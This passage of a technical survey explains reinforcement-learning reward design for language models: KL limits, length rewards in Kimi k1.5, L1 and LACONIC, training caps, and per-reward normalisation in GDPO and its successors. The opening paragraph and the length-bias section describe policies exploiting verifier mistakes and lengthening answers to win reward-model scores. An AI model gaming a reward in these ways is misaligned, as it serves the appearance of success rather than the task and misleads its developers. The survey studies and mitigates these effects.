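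*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that limiting a policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference keeps exploitation of the verifier's mistakes rare only if the reference rarely exploits them and the limit is small. For example, if the reference exploits the verifier in 0.1% of responses, a limit of 0.01 nats allows at most about 0.8%, but a limit of 1 nat allows up to 22%. A reference that is repeatedly replaced with the current policy, like DeepSeek's, offers less protection because each replacement can carry over any exploit the policy has already learned.

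*GUI-Libra* found a KL penalty crucial when training models to operate graphical interfaces. A program checks each action against a recorded demonstration, but other actions may be equally valid, and an early mistake changes every later screen. The penalty keeps the policy near the demonstrated actions and the screens they lead to, where the check is more informative.

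## Length of reasoning as a cost: Kimi k1.5 and L1

A language model needs a pass through the network for each token it writes, so a response of 3,000 tokens takes roughly three times as long to write as one of 1,000, and the extra computing costs more. RL still tends to lengthen responses, because reward models often give longer answers higher scores and, under a verified reward, longer reasoning can solve problems that shorter reasoning cannot. Kimi k1.5 and L1, two reasoning models from early 2025, include length in the total reward in different ways.

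### Why preference training lengthens answers

OpenAI's 2020 reward model already favoured longer summaries. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues set out to measure how much of the gain from preference training is due to length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in dialogue.

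They then sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. A policy that had only learned to write more would show no gain within a bin. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total gain in reward on general questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. Language model judges preferred the resulting policies to the supervised models in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models. On general questions, the length-only policy's answers averaged only 118 tokens, so the judges were not simply picking the longest text. Singhal and colleagues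 suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy reached the target length by writing more descriptively. The judges may themselves be biased towards length, so the result is better evidence about reward models and automatic judges than about what people want.

Correcting the bias proved difficult. A length penalty in the reward shortened the dialogue responses from 94 to 72 tokens, but the judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty did not raise the reward. Balancing the comparisons by length removed the bias from the reward model for general questions, but lowered the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The model had apparently learned little about quality apart from length. A verified reward gives no credit for length as such, so a developer can add a length penalty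 without having to offset a hidden preference for longer responses.

### Kimi k1.5 and length relative to the group

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi k1.5 on problems with checkable answers. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, report that responses lengthened as accuracy rose, most steeply on the hardest benchmarks. They considered the longest responses too expensive and added a length reward. For a group of responses to the same problem, it starts from

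s = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A correct response receives s, and a wrong one receives s only if s is negative, and otherwise zero. If all responses have the same length, they all receive zero. For responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the length rewards are:

| Length | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 |

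A short wrong answer gets no bonus, so the policy gains nothing by guessing, but a long wrong answer still loses reward. The total reward includes the length reward multiplied by a weight w. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0 before the length reward is added, a correct response gets at least 1 − 0.5w in total and a wrong one at most 0, so correct answers always score higher when w is below 2.

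Because the scale comes from the group, nobody has to choose a target length, and when a problem needs long solutions, they are compared with one another. The drawback is that the pressure to shorten persists however little the responses differ in length. Correct responses of 1,000, 1,005 and 1,010 tokens receive the same length rewards as those of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. When every response in a group is wrong, only length distinguishes them, so the policy can learn only to write less on a problem it has not yet solved.

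In preliminary experiments, the length reward slowed early training, so the team first trained without it, then added it at a constant weight. The groups of wrong answers may explain the slowdown, since they are most common early on, when the policy may still need to learn longer reasoning.

The Kimi Team also made a short-answer version of the model. After ordinary RL, they ran another phase with the length reward and a much lower maximum length. The short version scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, compared with 77.5% for the long version. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, it scored 94.6%, compared with 96.2%.

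### L1 and a length stated in the prompt

Kimi's penalty fixes the model's habits during training. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead let the user choose. They added an instruction such as "Think for 512 tokens" to each training problem, with a random length between 100 and 4,000. The reward for L1-Exact is

total reward = correct − α · |requested length − actual length|,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and α = 0.0003. A correct answer that misses the request by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. At a distance of more than 3,333 tokens, it earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length.

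A variant, L1-Max, treats the request as a maximum:

total reward = correct · clip( α · (requested length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1 ).

With the same α, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the requested length, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if 1,000 tokens longer. Wrong answers earn zero at any length. Unlike Kimi's length reward, this one does not push the policy to shorten its reasoning on problems it always gets wrong.

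Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, an open 1.5-billion-parameter model that others had already trained with RL on mathematics. The table gives its accuracy on two years of the AIME contest. The longer L1 setting is presumably 3,600 tokens, the longest requested length they tested.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| Further RL with a 4,000-token cap, no length reward | 32.1% | 25.4% |
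| L1-Exact, longer setting | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Exact, 1,024 tokens | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| L1-Max, longer setting | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| L1-Max, 1,024 tokens | 16.3% | 11.9% |

On the easier MATH problems, L1-Max reached 78.3% accuracy with an average of 541 tokens and 79.4% with 631. Across the mathematics tests, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of the token budget added a similar number of points.

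L1-Exact's average length on mathematics was within about 3% of the requested length. This average understates the error because responses that are too long offset those that are too short. For example, if a user requests 1,024 tokens twice and gets 600 and then 1,448, the average error is zero. The root-mean-square error, which prevents this cancellation, was 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at long budgets. Length control was less precise outside mathematics, with an average error of 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge.

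The control over length comes from training, since the same kind of instruction has little effect on a model that has not learned to follow it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used an average of 667 tokens when asked for 512 and 735 when asked for 1,024, with accuracy near 90% in both cases.

### A budget enforced by a multiplier

L1's α, like Kimi's w, is a fixed weight. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget B for the average length and let a Lagrange multiplier find the weight. The cost of a response is zero up to the budget and proportional to the excess above it:

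c = max( (length − B)/B, 0 ), total reward = correct − λ · c.

After each batch, the multiplier moves according to the average length of all responses:

λ ← λ + η · (average length/B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling Λ.

With B = 2,000 and λ = 0.5, a correct response earns 0.75 if it is 3,000 tokens long and 1 if it is 1,500. If a batch averages 3,000 tokens, a step size of 0.002 raises λ by 0.001. Liu and colleagues derive λ's ceiling, Λ, from the maximum response length in training, about 4,000 tokens. For this budget Λ = 1, and while λ is below that, even the longest correct answer earns more than a short wrong one.

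The cost has the same rectified form as in RePO, the successor to Safe RLHF. But the update of λ uses the plain average, as in Safe RLHF, so short responses can offset long ones. This offsetting was a flaw when the cost measured harm, but it is intended here because easy problems leave tokens to spare for hard ones.

When Liu and colleagues penalized every token instead of only those above the budget, the model collapsed early in training into extremely short, meaningless outputs. GRPO probably made this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When all responses in a group are correct or all are wrong, this division magnifies even tiny differences in the length term to full scale, as with DeepSeek's language reward. The rectified penalty is zero for every response within the budget, so there is no difference between them to magnify.

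Liu and colleagues compared several length controls on DeepScaleR-1.5B. Each cell gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The fixed penalty is Arora and Zanette's method.

| Control of length | AIME 2024 | MATH | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.8% (8,140) | 85.9% (3,019) | 51.1% (5,176) |
| Training cap only (GRPO) | 29.6% (6,122) | 85.3% (1,767) | 48.4% (3,484) |
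| Fixed penalty | 32.7% (6,440) | 82.0% (1,585) | 47.2% (3,277) |
| Maximum in the prompt (L1-Max) | 25.1% (2,979) | 83.5% (1,912) | 45.4% (2,231) |
| Multiplier, B = 2,000 (LACONIC) | 34.8% (3,976) | 85.6% (1,556) | 50.3% (2,462) |

Of the three length rewards, the multiplier gave the best balance. However, the comparison includes only one setting of the fixed penalty, and in theory a well-chosen fixed weight on the same cost could match the multiplier. ThinkPrune, which shortens reasoning in rounds without a multiplier, came close with 49.7% and 2,819 tokens. LACONIC's practical advantage is that a developer specifies a number of tokens instead of searching for a weight. Liu and colleagues changed the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 without retuning anything else, but average length on the four tests exceeded the budget by 23% to 64% because the multiplier is adjusted only on the training problems.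 L1's advantage is that one trained model works for many budgets.

*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) constrains accuracy instead of length, and looks for the shortest length budget that keeps accuracy above a threshold. While accuracy is high enough, λ stays small and the budget shrinks. This suits a developer who knows what accuracy a product needs but not how many tokens that takes.

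*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) combines a stated budget with multipliers. The method trains an agent on several budgets and keeps a separate multiplier λ for each, which limits the share of attempts that exceed that budget to δ. If δ were 5%, the agent could exceed the budget in one attempt out of 20, however little the other attempts used. The method omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would distort the balance that the multipliers are meant to set.

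### One price for easy and hard problems

At any point in training, a fixed penalty and a multiplier both apply the same penalty per token to every problem, even though extra tokens help much more on some problems than on others.

Suppose that a model solves a hard problem 30% of the time with 8,000 tokens of reasoning and 2% of the time with 1,000. It solves an easy problem 95% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 80% with 1,000. With a penalty of p per 1,000 tokens, the long attempt on the hard problem is worth 0.30 − 8p and the short one 0.02 − p, so the policy should switch to the short attempt once p exceeds 0.04. On the easy problem, it should use 2,000 tokens until p reaches 0.15. A penalty between 0.04 and 0.15 therefore leaves the easy answer unchanged but shortens the hard one, reducing its success rate from 30% to 2%.

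LACONIC's results at different budgets fit this pattern:

| Budget B | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% (8,140) | 85.9% (3,019) |
| 2,000 | 34.8% (3,976) | 85.6% (1,556) |
| 1,500 | 29.6% (3,458) | 84.4% (1,353) |
| 1,000 | 28.1% (2,665) | 83.8% (1,049) |

At the tightest budget, the model's score fell by 27% of its original value on AIME and by 2.5% on MATH, although it still used more than twice the budget on AIME. The short version of Kimi k1.5 had similar losses of 22% and 1.7%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain, but the gap between the two benchmarks is large in both studies. *SelfBudgeter* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also reports that L1 did poorly on the hard problems in AIME 2025.

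More recent models differ widely in how many tokens they need to solve hard problems. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares limits of 32,000 and 16,000 tokens. Under the lower limit, the accuracy of GLM-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, fell from 83.3% to 40.0% on AIME but only from 97.8% to 90.4% on MATH. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.3% on AIME under both limits, using 8,332 tokens on average.

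On easy problems, long reasoning may not improve accuracy. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 78.9% of basic questions correctly with about 379 tokens, while its reasoning version answered 72.2% correctly with about 6,066. But limiting the reasoning version to 1,024 tokens reduced its accuracy to 53.5%. Limiting tokens does not teach a model used to long reasoning to be brief, so it has to learn this in training.

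### A training cap that works as a penalty

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, plain GRPO shortened responses by a third and lost nine points on AIME, even though it had no length term. The likely cause is the cap of about 4,000 tokens on training responses. A response that reaches the cap before giving an answer receives no reward, so the cap acts as a severe length penalty outside the reward formula.

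Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, studied this effect in three open models of about 4 billion parameters. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO under an 8,000-token cap, then tested it on 60 AIME problems with different limits.

| Training | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens | Accuracy with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 50.4% | 56.5% |
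| GRPO, β = 0.001 | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with an extra penalty near the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| GRPO on easier problems | 20.7% | 72.0% |

The starting model did badly with 8,000 tokens because 95% of its responses were cut off at that limit. Training fixed this, but the trained model hardly benefited from a larger limit. A developer who tested only at 8,000 tokens would see the 41-point gain but not the 22-point loss at the larger limit. Adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue did not restore its accuracy.

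A stronger KL penalty preserved more of the starting model's ability to use long reasoning but produced a smaller gain within the cap. Changing the penalty's coefficient β therefore only shifted the balance between the two, and none of the other changes that Zavidnyi and colleagues tried removed the trade-off.

To isolate the cause, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on its own correct solutions of up to about 4,000 tokens. The model scored 83.0% at the 64,000-token limit when trained on solutions that had ended naturally, but 40.4% when trained on longer solutions that they had cut off and forced to an answer. The damage therefore comes from training on unfinished reasoning, not from the shortness of the examples.

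Accuracy also fell much less on other tasks. In the models trained under the 8,000-token cap, accuracy at 64,000 tokens fell by 25 points on AIME, averaged over three runs, but by only 2 points on graduate-level science questions and 1 point on programming. Average length fell from 11,150 to 4,560 tokens on the science questions and from 38,320 to 8,310 on programming. Whether a length penalty is too high therefore depends on the mix of problems users will bring.

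Some developers now leave part of that choice to the user. Zavidnyi and colleagues point to recent Qwen and DeepSeek models with a setting for reasoning effort. They suggest that stating the budget during training could keep a model from treating one cap as a permanent limit, but they have not tested this.

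## Normalising several rewards: GDPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. This magnified small differences in DeepSeek's language reward, and it also changes how several rewards combine, so they influence the policy in different proportions from the weights the developer set. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026), from a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them. The method's full name is group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization.

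### Written weights and effective weights

GRPO first adds the weighted rewards into a total R = w₁r₁ + … + w_n r_n. The advantage of response j is then

A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the responses to one prompt. The contribution of reward k to this advantage has a typical size of w_k · std(r_k) / std(R), so its influence depends on how much it varies within the group as well as on its weight. Suppose correctness and format both have a weight of 1, and their standard deviations in a group are 1.5 and 0.3. Correctness then has five times the influence of format. If every response in another group is equally correct, only format varies, and its weight cancels out. A weight of 0.01 would produce the same advantages as a weight of 1.

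GDPO normalises before it adds:

A_j = Σ_k w_k · (r_k,j − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k).

With GDPO, each reward that varies within the group contributes in proportion to its assigned weight, whatever its scale. GRPO instead normalises the total reward. In the simplest case, there are two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1, both with a weight of 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, so a response that meets both goals gets the same advantage as one that meets only one.

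| Totals | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

With two responses, GRPO still makes the better one more likely and only misjudges how much this prompt should count relative to others. In larger groups, the two methods can also disagree about responses to the same prompt. Suppose one of four responses is correct but long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and long:

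| Response | Correct | Short | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| Wrong but short (two responses) | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO favours the correct answer because only one response was correct while two were short. Dividing a reward by its own spread makes each point count for more when nearly all responses fail or nearly all succeed.

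GDPO does not distinguish between every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that each meet exactly one of two goals, and claim that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but with equal weights they cancel when added.

### The step across the batch

Adding more normalised rewards makes the advantages larger, which would make the policy updates larger too. GDPO therefore normalises the sums again, this time over all responses to all prompts in the batch. If a large batch has equal numbers of the first two kinds of prompt in the table of totals, the standard deviation is 1.12, and the advantages become ∓0.63 and ∓1.26. The second kind of prompt still counts twice as much as the first. Without this extra normalisation, some of the team's runs failed to converge.

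A simpler fix would be to keep GRPO's sum and skip the division. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ∓0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ∓1. Other developers had already dropped the division to avoid favouring questions of a certain difficulty. Liu and colleagues tested this version too.

### Tool calling, mathematics and code

In the tool-calling task, Qwen2.5 models learned to call external programs in a prescribed format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use.

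| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

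Without the division, the model never learned the format, although its correctness reward during training matched GDPO's. One plausible reason is that nothing then offsets the wider range of the correctness reward.

The team trained three reasoning models on mathematics for 500 steps. A response earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each cell gives accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

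| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, but higher accuracy in only 10. Its clearest gains over GRPO were on AIME, where both methods still reduced accuracy relative to the starting model.

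The training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show that, under both methods, the length reward rose nearly to its maximum within about 100 steps while the correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered, more strongly under GDPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness reward began to decline and its longest responses grew sharply, which Liu and colleagues call a partial training collapse. Under GDPO, both measures kept improving. The mathematics comparison appears to use one run per method, so the collapse may not occur every time.

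The coding experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model and four benchmarks. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods had about the same pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on every benchmark. For GDPO, adding the third reward reduced the bug rate from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests but lowered the pass rate on all four benchmarks, by up to 3.3 points. GDPO gives every reward an equal share by default, so a third reward reduces the share of the other two.

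### When one reward is much easier than another

A developer who cares more about correctness than length would lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

Part of the reason may be that the weight cancels under GRPO whenever all responses are equally correct. But GDPO keeps the weight in such groups, and the team's sampling procedure probably discarded many of them, so cancellation cannot fully explain the result. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the rewards' difference in difficulty. A policy can learn to write shorter responses much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems, so it increases the easier reward first at almost any weight.

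Their advice is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. In the new version, a response earns the length point only if it is also correct:

| Response | Separate rewards | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With separate rewards, a short wrong answer scores as well as a long correct one. The condition removes this tie and, much as L1-Max did, stops rewarding brevity on problems the policy cannot solve. With GDPO, adding the condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of responses were overlong. The condition also made the effect of changing the weight more predictable, with the share of overlong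 responses rising steadily as the team lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25.

In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) used both ideas at Apple to train models that describe images. They normalised the scores for accuracy, completeness and language separately, and report that this worked better than GRPO. A description earned its language score only if its length was within set limits relative to a reference description.

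### Safety as one reward among several

Giving each reward equal influence is a poor fit for safety, because a high task score can still offset a safety violation. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, argue that safety failures should not be traded against task progress. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to talk to simulated dementia patients as a caregiver, and a judge model flagged dialogues in which the caregiver acted unsafely, such as by coercing a distressed patient.

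A weakness of GDPO's normalisation is that it penalises safety violations least in the groups where they are most common. Suppose the safety reward is 1 for a safe dialogue and 0 for an unsafe one, with ten dialogues per group. If one dialogue is unsafe, its safety advantage is −2.85. If five are unsafe, each gets −0.95, and if nine are, each gets −0.32. If all ten are unsafe, there is no penalty.

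Song and colleagues' method, T²-GRPO, handles safety separately instead of adding it to the other rewards. A safe dialogue keeps its advantage from the other rewards, which lies between −5 and 5, while an unsafe one gets an advantage of −16 at every turn, however well it did otherwise. The method also rewards each turn that calms the patient, and it replaces standardised scores with ranks to limit the effect of a single unusual score.

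| Training | Care quality (0 to 1) | Dialogues with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the safety veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto accounts for most of the reduction in violations. Adding the veto to GDPO alone slightly lowered care quality, but the full method shows no such loss. A different company's model judged the final dialogues, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to score well with its training judge. However, the patients were simulated, and violations still occurred at a rate of 2.1% despite the veto in training.

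### Weights that follow the stage of training

In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that policies learn some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly every response earns a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and GDPO magnifies them. Suppose four responses score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on a reward the policy has almost mastered, and 1, 0, 0 and 0 on one it is still learning. GDPO gives the first response a combined advantage of 0.28 and the second 0.72. The second ranks higher because it scored 0.10 more on the nearly mastered reward, even though only the first earned the reward the policy is still learning.

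Stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW) sets each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). If the whole batch looked like these four responses, the weights would be about 0.04 and 1.96, and the advantages would be 2.89 and −0.93. The first response would again rank far above the second.

He and colleagues tested SAW on tool calling and on summaries of Reddit posts. Adding it to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The combined score for summaries rose from 18.8 to 19.1 out of 20, but the judge model that gave these scores had also supplied the training rewards. These gains are small, and SAW's main attraction is that it adds little training time. It lengthened each training step by less than 3%, while an earlier method that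 sets weights from the gradients of each reward lengthened it by 159% to 189%.

Adding a constant to every score also changes the coefficient of variation. This makes the coefficient awkward to use with reward models trained on comparisons, whose zero point is arbitrary. He and colleagues tested only pairs of rewards.

### Separate policies for separate rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, avoid combining the rewards during training. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns to fail on any of them. All of these share a single network, and a learned prefix selects among them. To write each token, PRISM combines their logits, the scores from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities:

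combined logits = Σ_k α_k · z_k − γ · z_negative.

A developer can adjust the balance without retraining by changing the weights α_k. The idea follows from the formula for the optimal policy in the first section, where a sum of rewards in the exponent becomes a product of separate factors. The formula applies to complete responses, so mixing token by token only approximates it. In theory the mixture offers no better trade-off than a weighted sum of the rewards, but training on each reward separately may reduce interference between conflicting rewards and so get closer to the optimum. With two rewards, the method needs about three times the computation per token.

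On science questions with rewards for format and accuracy, PRISM's overall score was 62.7 with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Most of the difference came from format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, 81% of PRISM's responses followed the format and its accuracy was 33%, compared with 26% and 28% for GDPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PRISM led the best alternative by only 0.6 points. The paper also reports a lead of 8.0 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of the averages used to calculate it does not match its components. Recalculating that average in the same way as the others reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

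### Conditional rewards among correct answers

Making length conditional on correctness settles how a wrong answer compares with a correct one, but length still determines the advantages when all answers are correct. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, October 2026) shows how large this effect can be. If eight responses are all correct and one has a slightly lower length reward than the others, that response's summed advantage before the batch step is −2.47, even if the difference is only 0.01. In a group with four correct responses of acceptable length and four wrong ones, each wrong response gets −1.87. A correct response that is slightly too long can therefore be penalised more than a wrong response in another group.

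To measure the damage, they trained models with GDPO on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing tasks. Each task had a primary reward and a conditional length reward, and writing also had a conditional score from a reward model. For Qwen3-4B, removing all the conditional rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3.

CONCUR keeps the conditional rewards but adjusts their normalised scores as little as possible so that a response with a higher primary reward never gets a lower adjusted score than one with a lower primary reward. For example, if three responses have primary rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and normalised length scores of 0, −1 and 1, the first two scores are in the wrong order. CONCUR changes both to −0.5 and leaves the third at 1. By default, CONCUR also gives equal scores to all responses with the maximum primary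 reward.

Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the default version scored 58.7, 64.0 and 59.1 with three models, compared with 54.3, 58.4 and 53.9 for GDPO and 54.2, 58.0 and 54.5 for SAW. But the benchmarks measured only the quality of the answers, not their brevity. On mathematics, where the primary reward is 0 or 1, CONCUR removes all pressure to shorten correct answers, so it comes close to dropping the length reward. The average length reward of correct mathematics answers fell during training. A developer who wants shorter solutions would therefore need to know how much longer the solutions became in exchange for the extra accuracy. The writing results are more informative about the method, because CONCUR scored higher than GDPO both with and without the conditional rewards. The gains over GDPO were smaller with a second judge model.

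### GDPO and GRPO in other teams' tests

Each of these teams evaluated its own method, so the results for those methods are not independent. The teams' results for GDPO and GRPO are a more useful check on GDPO, because both were baselines and the teams had little reason to favour either.

| Test | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | 32.6 | 33.8 |
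| Same, 3 billion parameters | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Same team, summaries (out of 20) | 18.2 | 18.8 |
| Liang and colleagues, science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Same, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Same, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 68.0 |
| Song and colleagues, care quality (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Leng and colleagues, four tasks, Qwen3-4B | 54.7 | 54.3 |
| Same, Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Same, OLMo-3-7B | 55.3 | 53.9 |

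GDPO did better in six of the ten tests, and several differences are below one point. The tool-calling result with 3 billion parameters is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues reported for the same base model and training data, although the two teams used different versions of the benchmark. GRPO's normalisation can mathematically give different combinations of rewards the same advantage, but correcting this has not reliably produced a better model.
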